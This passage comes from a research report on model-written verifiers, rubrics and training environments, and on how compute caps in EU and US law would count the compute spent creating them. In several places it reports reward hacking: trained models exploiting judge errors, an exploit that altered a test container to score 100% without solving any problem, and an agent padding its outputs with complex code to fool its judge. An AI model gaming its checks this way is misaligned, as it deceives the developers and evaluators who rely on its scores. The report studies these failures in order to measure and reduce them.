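| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Most of these judges tend to score too generously, unlike the verifiers in VerifierBench. *MetaRubric* (2026), for example, describes judges that give high marks to empty assurances even when the required content is missing.

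Training makes the judge's mistakes more common, because the model learns which ones earn reward. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge newly credited a model with meeting. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these credits early in medical training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A more expensive judge therefore removed much of the problem, which supports the view that data quality comes down to compute.

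In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that scores from a cheap training judge and a judge that cost 20 times as much diverged in the same way. On science questions, the expensive judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak while the cheap judge's score kept rising. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced the fall to about 16 points without raising the cost of judging.

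#### Flaws in the rubric itself

A perfect judge can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge to train a model on medical tasks, then had the three reference models compare its responses from before and after training. The reference models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

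Models also write worse rubrics than experts do. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had judging models choose the better one. Seven models chose correctly in 47–60% of cases when they used their own rubrics, and in 73–85% when they used rubrics written by experts. Many of the worse answers were longer or looked more polished, which made the pairs unusually hard, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work.

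One request was for Java code to convert any SQL database query into one for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The expert rubric required the answer to admit that covering every case was unrealistic. The model's rubric called for particular programming tools and required full coverage, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query over one that was honest about handling only some.

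Sampling more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with 4 generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and several rounds of revision didn't help either. By contrast, going from two expert criteria to eight raised another model's accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%.

Within three months, *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) had nearly closed the gap on the same benchmark. Its system compares good and bad answers, writes criteria that tell them apart, and keeps those that work best on difficult pairs. With the same judge, its rubrics gave 82.8% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for ordinary model-written rubrics and 83.1% for expert ones. On safety questions, they still trailed the expert rubrics by almost 9 points.

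The system learned from about 36,600 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. This is good evidence for Exchange, since a reusable collection of judgements replaced the work of writing a rubric for each task. The result doesn't show that models can find the criteria without people. The training pairs came from one of the collections used to build RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the test may still have favoured their system.

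### Verifiers made by people are often wrong too

A model-written verifier only needs to be about as good as a human-made one to replace it, and human-made verifiers have serious flaws.

In the best-known case, SWE-bench Verified, three software engineers reviewed each of the 500 problems before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of them, with at least six engineers for each problem. The engineers found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. This figure isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and such problems are more likely to be flawed. However, the roughly 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed.

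Most of the flaws would make a verifier reject good work. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required details of one specific solution. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. A model-based filter first flagged 286 problems. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were confirmed as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem, and this review confirmed 249. The agents came fairly close to the engineers, but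 were less likely to identify the main flaw as weak tests that let incomplete work pass. Nobody reviewed the problems that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true number may be higher.

These flaws also affect the scores of self-play and generated environments on both benchmarks. Comparisons between methods on the same problems are still informative, but the absolute scores are less so.

Other human-made verifiers are too lenient. *Veritas* tested the official verifiers for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. On 33 tasks, the verifier accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong detail. On another 23, an agent that did nothing received full marks. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because of flaws in the source materials. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

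Experts could probably write better tests than the SWE-bench figures suggest. Programmers wrote the SWE-bench tests to check their own changes, and the benchmarks' creators later reused them to judge other people's solutions. But people designed τ²-bench's verifiers to score agents, and many of those failed too.

### How small error rates spoil hard tasks

Verifier errors do the most harm where correct attempts are rare. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right, $t$ the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Among accepted attempts, the share that are wrong is

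$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 attempts are right, it accepts 45 of them and 47 or 48 of the 950 wrong ones. About 51% of the accepted attempts are therefore wrong.

| Attempts that are right | Accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 85% |

A verifier that is adequate for easy tasks is poor for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which are the ones developers need most as the model improves.

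If the developer trains the model to imitate accepted attempts, about half of the examples in the 5% case teach it something wrong. Reinforcement learning can tolerate more errors, because a right attempt is still 18 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) summarizes research showing that, in a simple model of training, random errors don't prevent learning as long as the verifier accepts right attempts more often than wrong ones. Systematic errors, which reward the same mistake every time, can stop or reverse progress.

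But systematic errors don't always do visible damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 simple programming tasks. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, which accepted many wrong programs. Others used about a hundred generated tests per task instead. After 400 steps, the main model scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks when trained with the original tests than with the generated ones. The model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before this training, and they didn't become more common. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

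### What extra checking can and cannot remove

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. If $q$ is the true quality of a response, $b$ the judge's bias and $\epsilon_i$ the noise in check $i$, the average of $n$ checks is

$$q + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i$$

Increasing $n$ reduces the noise but not the bias. In the 5% example, requiring an attempt to pass two independent checks would cut the share of accepted attempts that are wrong from 51% to about 6%. If both checks made exactly the same mistakes, the share would stay at 51%. For a case in between, suppose that 3% of wrong attempts exploit a flaw that every check shares. Even if repeated checking removed all the other wrong attempts without rejecting any more right ones, 39% of the accepted attempts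 would still be wrong.

Besides repeating a check, more compute can run a stronger judge or agents that look for ways to cheat. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any problem. It worked because the tests ran in a container that the agent could alter. This kind of search finds faults that its operators can recognize once they see them, such as a perfect score when no problem was solved.

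Models can also repair tasks. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a system checked and corrected generated web environments. In a separate audit of 720 of the tasks, the share that the system had wrongly marked as feasible fell from 12.4% to 2.3%.

Shared errors are harder to find because they produce no disagreement between checks. In the banking task, the verifier and its test left out the same lookup. In the database request, the model wrote its criteria as if the task were possible. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges made much the same mix of mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement. Using different models therefore may not make the checks independent.

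When the checks miss an error, finding it requires outside evidence, such as a program's output, a written policy, a customer's complaint or an expert's verdict. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent in training that learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the judging model to accept them wrongly. The researchers noticed and stopped this by adding a style check. People had to find the problem, but the new check could then run on any number of attempts.

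### An audit of both kinds of verifier

The existing comparisons can't show whether models have caught up with experts, because VerifierBench and *Veritas* both score model-written verifiers against official ones. The researchers first screened out official verifiers with known flaws, but a model-written verifier can still be marked wrong for correctly rejecting something that an official one accepts.

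An audit by outside experts would avoid this. For several hundred tasks, from software repair to refund requests and medical advice, experts would write one set of verifiers and models would write another, using several amounts of compute. Agents would then attempt the tasks, including some agents trained against each verifier, since models find some loopholes only after many attempts. Experts who had written none of the verifiers would judge a sample of the attempts without seeing either verifier's scores.

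The audit would give both error rates for each verifier, along with the hours and FLOP spent making it. If the model-written verifiers matched the experts' with an affordable amount of compute, Exchange would hold for one of the most expensive kinds of human work. If their error rates stopped falling while still well above the experts', people would have to keep doing part of the checking. The result would probably differ between software repair and medical advice, and the auditors would need to repeat the audit as agents got better at finding loopholes.

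## Whether models need fresh material from the real world

A task can have a sound verifier and still be poor training for the work a developer wants a model to do. The third disagreement is over where useful training tasks come from. If data quality comes down to compute, a model trained on much of the internet should be able to generate tasks that prepare it for real work. The opposing view is that such tasks keep covering what the model has already learned, so developers have to keep adding outside material.

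### Three meanings of "real"

Experiments on this question are hard to compare, because "real" material can mean different things:

- Existing text and code, such as web pages, textbooks and public repositories. This is a stock, which a developer can copy once and use in any number of training runs. The repositories in Self-Play SWE-RL belong here.
- Live systems that somebody else runs, such as a search engine or an airline's booking service. These provide a flow, because they keep changing.
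- People's verdicts on finished work, such as a client's opinion of a report. These are also a flow, and each one takes some of a person's time.

A fixed stock of real-world material is a one-off input, so Sufficiency allows for it. A continuing flow of new material counts as a recurring input if training stalls without it. A recording of a live system counts as stock because it no longer changes.

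*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains agents in "live" environments, which are 20 tool servers that its researchers built. An account balance on these servers changes after a transfer, but no data comes from outside the laboratory. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) goes further and uses an 8-billion-parameter model to simulate the tasks, users, tools and judge. One reason it gives is that real online services are expensive and unstable.

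### Self-play with a library

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave the proposer a library of 20,000 web documents, half on mathematics and half on general subjects. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from it. The solver, which is the same model, sees only the question. The passage gives the proposer information that the solver may lack, and it supplies the correct answer without an interpreter or a majority vote. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's eight attempts succeed.

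One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer used it to ask for the Moon's diameter. Later it used the same passage to ask how far a planet must be from its star if the planet's moon produces perfect eclipses, which takes several steps to work out. Extra compute can produce harder tasks from the same document, much as more search can find better chess moves under the same rules.

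A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 43.9 on 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning when trained with documents, and 40.7 when trained without them. But Liu and colleagues also report 40.7 for Absolute Zero in their main comparison. If both figures come from the same run, the two setups also differed in the kind of task, the proposer's reward and the training method, so the documents may not explain the whole 3.2-point difference.

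A cleaner experiment changed only what was in the library. The table compares its results with those of R-Zero, which uses no documents.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| R-Zero | 45.0 | 29.9 |
| General documents only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics documents only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Each half of the library helped the model with the subject it covered, but on the other subject the model did no better than R-Zero did without any documents. The choice of outside material therefore largely determined what the model got better at. Documents can also help when they don't supply answers. In SPADE, they supplied ideas for environments but no answers, and removing them still lowered the score.

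These results don't show that the material has to be new to the model. The documents came from large web crawls, and the base model had probably already been trained on much of the same text. A passage may have helped by directing the proposer to a topic it would not have chosen otherwise.

A fixed library could also run out of useful material. Liu and colleagues, who attributed stalled self-play to a shortage of learnable information, argue that adding a fixed collection doesn't remove the limit, because the model ends up training repeatedly on the same material. But they accept that a model can keep drawing richer questions from a document it has already used. SPICE used each document only two or three times, which is too few to show when a library stops being useful.

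### A small seed of human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a few human examples to self-play. Its method, R-Few, builds on R-Zero and draws the examples from 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The proposer gets up to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on both the human examples and the generated questions, except those that are very easy or very hard for it. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks.

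| Training | Human examples | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the examples, the larger model slightly outscored General-Reasoner, which trained on all of them. The smaller model's score was only about 40% of the way from R-Zero's to General-Reasoner's.

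The examples seem to have kept the proposer from repeating itself. Under R-Zero, a measure of variety in the questions' wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It then recovered, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long. Under R-Few, both variety and length stayed steady.

Some of R-Few's lead came from selecting questions by difficulty rather than from the human examples. When Yu and colleagues stopped doing this, the larger model's average fell to about 55.3, erasing nearly half of its three-point lead over R-Zero. The comparison between 1% and 5% isolates the effect of the human examples better because only their number changed. Using five times as many raised the score by 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

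The examples may not have needed to be questions. In the same comparison, SPICE used documents without questions or answers and scored 51.4 with the smaller model and 55.4 with the larger one. Plain text therefore did about as well as a few thousand worked examples, though small differences mean little because the SPICE scores come from a separate set of runs.

### Tasks from search results and web data

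Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, trained agents to answer questions by searching. A proposer starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it. Before the question enters training, a solver has to answer it from the documents the proposer found, without searching, to show that the evidence supports the answer. The solver then attempts the question again with only the search tool.

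The proposer can exploit a check that uses only the documents it was given. For example, from five biographies it could generate the question "Who was born earliest?", which is easy to answer with those biographies at hand but can't realistically be answered by searching all of Wikipedia. Lu and colleagues made this harder by mixing four unrelated documents into the check.

A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters improved its average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 41.5 to 49.5. It reached only about 42.2 when the documents weren't used to verify the questions, so nearly all of the gain depended on that check. Every version had access to search, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents helped the proposer write better questions. None of the outside material was newly collected, since the agents searched a saved copy of Wikipedia from 2018 and the starting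 answers came from public training sets.

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drew more of its environments from real-world material than Agent World Model, a separate system that invented its apps from the names of websites. Agent-World starts from descriptions of real tools and from company documents that specify what a product should do. An agent then searches the web for data on each topic and organizes it into a database. A coding agent writes tools for using the database, and the system keeps those that pass more than half of their tests. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

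The 8-billion-parameter model trained in these environments averaged 54.6 over the three parts of τ²-bench. (The published average of 61.8 appears to leave out the airline tasks, where the model scored lowest.) It scored 51.4 on BFCL V4 and 8.9 on MCP-Mark, which tests agents on services such as GitHub and Notion. EnvScaler, which used environments that models had invented, scored 37.9, 47.6 and 5.6 on the same three benchmarks, and Agent World Model scored lower than EnvScaler on all three.

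However, the lead can't be credited to the web data. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 40,000 trajectories from a version of ByteDance's Doubao model, and it also received extra tasks aimed at its weaknesses. Dong and colleagues varied the number of environments but not the source of their contents. Going from none to all 1,978 raised the average score on four groups of tasks from 18.4 to 38.5, with smaller gains after the first 500. To isolate the effect of the web data, they would have to keep the tools and tasks the same and replace the data with records made up by a model.

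### Training on simulated and real tools

The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. The team trained a language model to predict how software responds to an agent's actions in seven kinds of environment, including command lines, phones and web search. They then trained one agent with this simulator and another with live search. On WideSearch, a test in which agents gather many facts from the web, the agent trained in simulation scored 50.3% and the one trained with live search 45.6%.

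The simulator's advantage is that developers can instruct it to hide an answer or return only part of a result, so that the agent has to keep looking. A real search engine creates such difficulties only by chance. Real tools are therefore not always the best ones to practise on, even for an agent that will later use them.

But the simulator learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments. Some came from virtual machines and tool servers that the team ran, and others from public recordings of people's command-line sessions. GPT-5, which had no such training, was a worse substitute for software in the Agent World Model experiments. The result supports replacing real environments with a simulator during the agent's training, once somebody has collected a large stock of real behaviour. It doesn't show how quickly the simulator would go out of date when the software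 changed.

Documentation alone may not be enough to build a good copy of a tool. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded uses of the real ones. Copies written from the documentation gave generic error messages, while copies based on the tools' observed behaviour reproduced the real error codes and formats. The responses of the second group also scored roughly three times as high on two measures of similarity to the real ones. The comparison didn't measure how well agents learned from the copies, but it is a good example of a running system providing information that existing text lacked.

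Some differences between training and real use are easy to simulate once developers know about them. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests agents with untidy requests, irrelevant tools, misleading tool descriptions and errors while a tool is running. Its remedy, borrowed from robotics, is to vary these conditions at random during training. Compute can produce any number of variations, but someone first has to notice what goes wrong in real use. *EnvSimBench* (2026) notes a similar limit in its own tests of simulators, which measure how well a model reproduces behaviour that someone has specified. Success on them doesn't establish that the model can reproduce unwritten rules.

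### How much outside material has to keep arriving

The need for outside material could continue while its share of the training data shrinks. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show this with a simple model of repeated training. Let $Q_t$ be what the model would produce at round $t$, and let $P$ be the real distribution it should match. Each new version learns from a mixture of the two:

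$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the share of outside material. After $t$ rounds, the fraction of the original error that remains is

$$\beta_t = (1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1})$$

Suppose the share of outside material is one half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. After $t$ rounds, the remaining error is $1/(t+1)$ of the original, which is 1% after 99 rounds and approaches zero. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error never falls below half its original level. The share can shrink every round and the error will still approach zero, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit.

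This calculation assumes that the real distribution never changes. If it changed after round 100, the slower of these two schedules would need about 900 more rounds to remove 90% of the new error, whereas it removed 90% of the original error in only nine rounds. An agent that uses frequently updated software would therefore need a share of outside material that doesn't keep shrinking.

The model covers imitation but not rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning. Zenil and colleagues also count proof checkers, measurements and failed experiments as outside correction. By that standard, self-play in Lean is not a closed loop, even if people never add another theorem. But an agent can't learn from a proof checker that an airline has changed its refund policy.

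### What small seeds and benchmark scores can show

The experiments varied existing material much more than they varied either flow.

| Experiment | Real material | What changed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Existing documents | Whether there were documents, and their subject |
| R-Few | Existing questions and answers | The share of the collection used |
| Search Self-Play | A saved copy of Wikipedia | Nothing about the material |
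| Agent-World | Saved web data and tool descriptions | The number of environments |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Live search | Live search or a trained simulator |
| MCP-Persona | Recorded use of a live system | Whether the copies drew on observed behaviour; no agent trained on them |

None of these studies varied people's judgments of finished work, the input that takes the most human time, so they can't show whether a model needs a steady supply of those judgments.

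R-Few's results suggest that human input could be cheap, but they don't show that it is necessary. R-Zero improved without any examples, and plain documents did about as well as R-Few's seed. If an agent needed a seed of about 2,300 tasks at the \$200 to \$2,000 per task that laboratories usually pay, the seed would cost roughly \$0.5 million to \$5 million, compared with 100 times as much for 232,000 tasks. An agent might need more tasks than this, because R-Few trained the solver for only 100 steps, so a longer run might have needed new examples, and tasks for agents are more varied than questions with short answers.

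R-Few also can't show how much human work compute replaced, because Yu and colleagues didn't train a model on the 5% alone. The other 95% may have added little, so self-play may have had little to replace. If a model trained on the 5% alone had done much worse, R-Few's result would be strong evidence for Exchange.

Good benchmark scores can overstate how well a model would do real work. Most of these tests have short answers that somebody already knows, while a professional may have to find out what a client wants and notice when the records are wrong. Even among tests of tool use, one can miss a large difference between models that another shows. Agent-World's 14-billion-parameter model scored 55.8 on BFCL V4, slightly above the 54.1 of DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model. On MCP-Mark, Agent-World's model scored 13.3 and DeepSeek's scored 36.7.

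Low scores without outside material also need careful interpretation. General documents may have helped SPICE because they covered the subjects of its exams. That would show that a model needs to practise on the right topics, and a developer could perhaps ensure this with a list of topics instead of a library of documents.

### A test with and without new material

A better experiment would train several copies of one model with the same total compute, including the compute for generating tasks and running simulators. Every copy would start with the same library of text, code and recorded tool use, collected up to a fixed date. The first copy would get nothing more, the second would get new documents and code as they appeared, the third would get access to live systems, and the fourth would get experts' verdicts on samples of its work. Repeating the comparison with several amounts of compute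 would show whether any advantage grew or shrank as compute increased.

Professionals would write the test from recent, unpublished work and judge the results without knowing which copy produced them. Some tasks would depend on things that changed after the library's closing date, such as a tax rule or a booking system. Others would need only skills and facts the library covered.

If the copy with the closed library fell behind only on tasks involving changes, developers would need outside material mainly to keep models up to date, and Sufficiency could still hold for general skill. If it fell behind on both kinds of task, and the gap grew with more compute, developers would keep needing outside material for general skill too. The other copies' results would show whether new text would be enough or whether developers would need live systems or people's time.

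## What each answer means for limits on compute

A compute cap can slow the creation of environments only if creating them uses a noticeable share of the cap. The share depends on how much compute the work takes and how much of that compute legally counts toward the cap.

### The compute needed to create tasks

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 software tasks for an agent with 40 billion active parameters, and uses the same model to write them. A rough estimate needs several more assumptions:

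- The model writes ten candidates for each task that the developer keeps.
- Writing and repairing those ten takes 2 million tokens in total, or 200,000 each.
- Screening takes eight rollouts per candidate, with 100,000 tokens in each rollout.
- Training uses each kept task once, with 64 new rollouts of the same length.
- Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and updating the model on it takes another 6. The European Commission also uses 6 in its formula for estimating training compute.

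Let $N$ be the number of active parameters and $T$ the number of kept tasks. For each kept task, let $W$ be the tokens spent on writing and $k$ the number of candidates. Each candidate gets $r$ screening rollouts, each kept task gets $G$ training rollouts, and every rollout has $L$ tokens. Then

$$C_{\text{create}} = 2NT(W + krL) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{train}} = 8NTGL$$

| Step | Tokens per kept task | FLOP for 100,000 tasks | Share of $10^{24}$ | Share of $10^{25}$ | Share of $10^{26}$ |
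|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and repair | 2 million | $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| Screening | 8 million | $6.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 6.4% | 0.64% | 0.064% |
| Training once | 6.4 million | $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 20% | 2.0% | 0.20% |

Creating the tasks, which includes writing and screening them, takes $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Four-fifths of that goes to screening, so the amount of compute depends mostly on how carefully the developer selects tasks.

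The allowance for writing is generous, since Agent World Model spent about 6 cents per task, which would buy only 4,000 tokens at \$15 per million. The estimate leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones, which could add considerably to the compute needed for such long rollouts. It also leaves out running the software, but this adds very little. Ten minutes on a processor core that performs 10 billion operations a second comes to $6 \times 10^{12}$ operations, less than a thousandth of the compute needed to generate one rollout.

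#### When creation would reach a cap

Each row of the next table changes only the assumptions it names.

| Change | Creation (FLOP) | Training once (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.0 \times 10^{22}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 500,000 tokens per rollout | $3.4 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 64 screening rollouts per candidate | $5.3 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 100 candidates per kept task | $8.0 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
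| 1 million tasks | $8.0 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 400 billion active parameters | $8.0 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 1 million tasks, 500,000 tokens and 64 screening rollouts | $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ |

No single change brings the compute used for creation to $10^{24}$ FLOP. Any two together would bring it to between $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP. The combination in the last row passes $10^{25}$, and with 400 billion active parameters as well, it would pass $10^{26}$.

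These changes are large but not far-fetched. Alibaba's Qwen team has already built more than 800,000 software tasks, and the half-million-token rollout comes from Mechanize's projection. Eight rollouts will usually all fail on a task with a 2% pass rate, so a developer who wants to find such tasks reliably would need closer to 64.

The long self-play run in Lean was much smaller. Generating its 6 billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model took about $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. If Bailey and colleagues had also updated the model on every token, the total would have been $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or about 1/3,000 of $10^{24}$ FLOP. Training the model they started from probably took far more. For example, training 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a thousand times as much as generating the self-play tokens.

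### What the laws count

The European Union has the broadest rule. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards the $10^{25}$ threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, the compute for the nine candidates that a developer rejects for each task it keeps should count too.

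The guidelines list several exceptions, including:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other diagnostic work that doesn't improve the model
- research that helps only through the lessons people draw from it, and failed experiments in generating data
- training a parent model whose outputs then train another model
- training reward models and other auxiliary models.

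Under these exceptions, a developer who trained on Agent World Model's environments could leave out the compute that GPT-5 used to write them, because the environments are public. If the developer had GPT-5 write private environments instead, it would have to count the compute used to write them, but apparently not the compute used to train GPT-5.

Screening is harder to classify because measuring a pass rate resembles an evaluation but also determines which tasks enter training, and so helps to improve the model. If a court treated screening as diagnostic, the compute counted for creation in the main estimate would fall by 80%. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

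California and New York use a higher threshold and describe the compute that counts toward it more narrowly. California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definition. Rollouts are part of reinforcement learning, so they presumably count. Neither definition mentions synthetic data, so it is unclear whether tasks that a model wrote before training would count.

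| Text | Threshold | Rollouts during training | Tasks written beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's guidelines | $10^{25}$ | Count | Count unless public |
| Proposal by Erben and colleagues | $10^{26}$ | Count | Don't count if other models could reuse them |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Presumably count | Not mentioned |
| New York's RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Presumably count | Not mentioned |

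Under all three laws, a developer may exceed the threshold but then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, proposed an actual limit in a draft treaty that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training runs above $10^{23}$. Post-training follows a model's initial training on text and includes reinforcement learning on tasks. How much the ban would restrict the creation of environments depends on whether "training" includes writing and screening tasks or only the runs that change a model's parameters.

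#### Changes in 2026

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York simplified its definition in 2026 by removing a dollar-cost threshold and a separate test for knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The distillation test had covered some models whose own training compute fell below the compute threshold.

On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. A package of amendments to the AI Act also took effect that summer, but the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mostly concern deadlines and rules for high-risk systems, and none of them changes the $10^{25}$ threshold.

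That threshold may still change. An internal Commission note listed a review of it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. Erben and colleagues had already recommended raising it to $10^{26}$ to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At that level, the main estimate for creation would be less than a thousandth of the threshold.

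### What a cap would do in four cases

#### Quality comes down to compute that the law counts

In this case a cap limits environments directly, because each task the developer creates leaves less compute for everything else. Suppose a law bans training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and counts the compute used to create tasks toward that limit, and a developer has already used $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP on a model's initial training. Creating a task and training on it once takes about $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP under the main assumptions, so the remaining $3 \times 10^{23}$ would be enough for about 105,000 tasks. The developer could make the tasks better by writing and screening more candidates, but would then have enough compute for fewer of them.

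Under a rule such as the EU's, the developer could keep creating tasks but would have further duties once total compute passed the threshold.

A cap works this way only if quality keeps rising with compute even when the amount of compute is large compared with the cap. The Lean experiment found useful gains over a long run, but it used less than a thousandth of the compute allowed by even the lowest cap considered here.

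#### Quality comes down to compute that the law doesn't count

If the same ban counted only the reinforcement learning run, the remaining $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would be enough to train on about 146,000 tasks, 39% more. The developer could also use any amount of uncounted compute to improve the tasks. If a third of them would have taught the model nothing, better screening could replace those and raise the number of useful tasks by 50% for the same counted compute.

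A developer could go further and replace reinforcement learning with search distillation. It would generate 64 attempts at a task before training, then train the model to imitate the best one. The attempts would take $5.1 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP and the imitation only $2.4 \times 10^{16}$. If the law counted only the imitation, the counted compute per task would be about 85 times smaller than with reinforcement learning. The model might learn less from one good example than from comparing 64 attempts, but the reduction gives the developer a strong reason to try.

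A cap of this kind wouldn't slow the creation of environments. It could even speed it up, because developers could create environments to improve a model without using any of the allowance.

#### Quality comes down to compute too cheap for the cap to matter

In the main estimate, creating the training data takes compute equal to 0.8% of the EU threshold. Counting it would change a model's legal status only if the model's other compute were no more than 0.8% below the threshold. The European Commission accepts much larger errors, of up to 30%, in estimates of training compute. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute.

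Small amounts of compute can greatly affect what a model can do. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on good synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the original training, though that figure appears to leave out the compute used to generate the data.

In this case, a cap on compute would have almost no effect on environment creation, and it would make little difference whether the law counted the compute used for it. The main estimate fits this case best for thresholds of $10^{25}$ and above. It could stop fitting if developers started to screen much larger sets of tasks with much longer rollouts.

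#### Quality depends on human inputs that no cap touches

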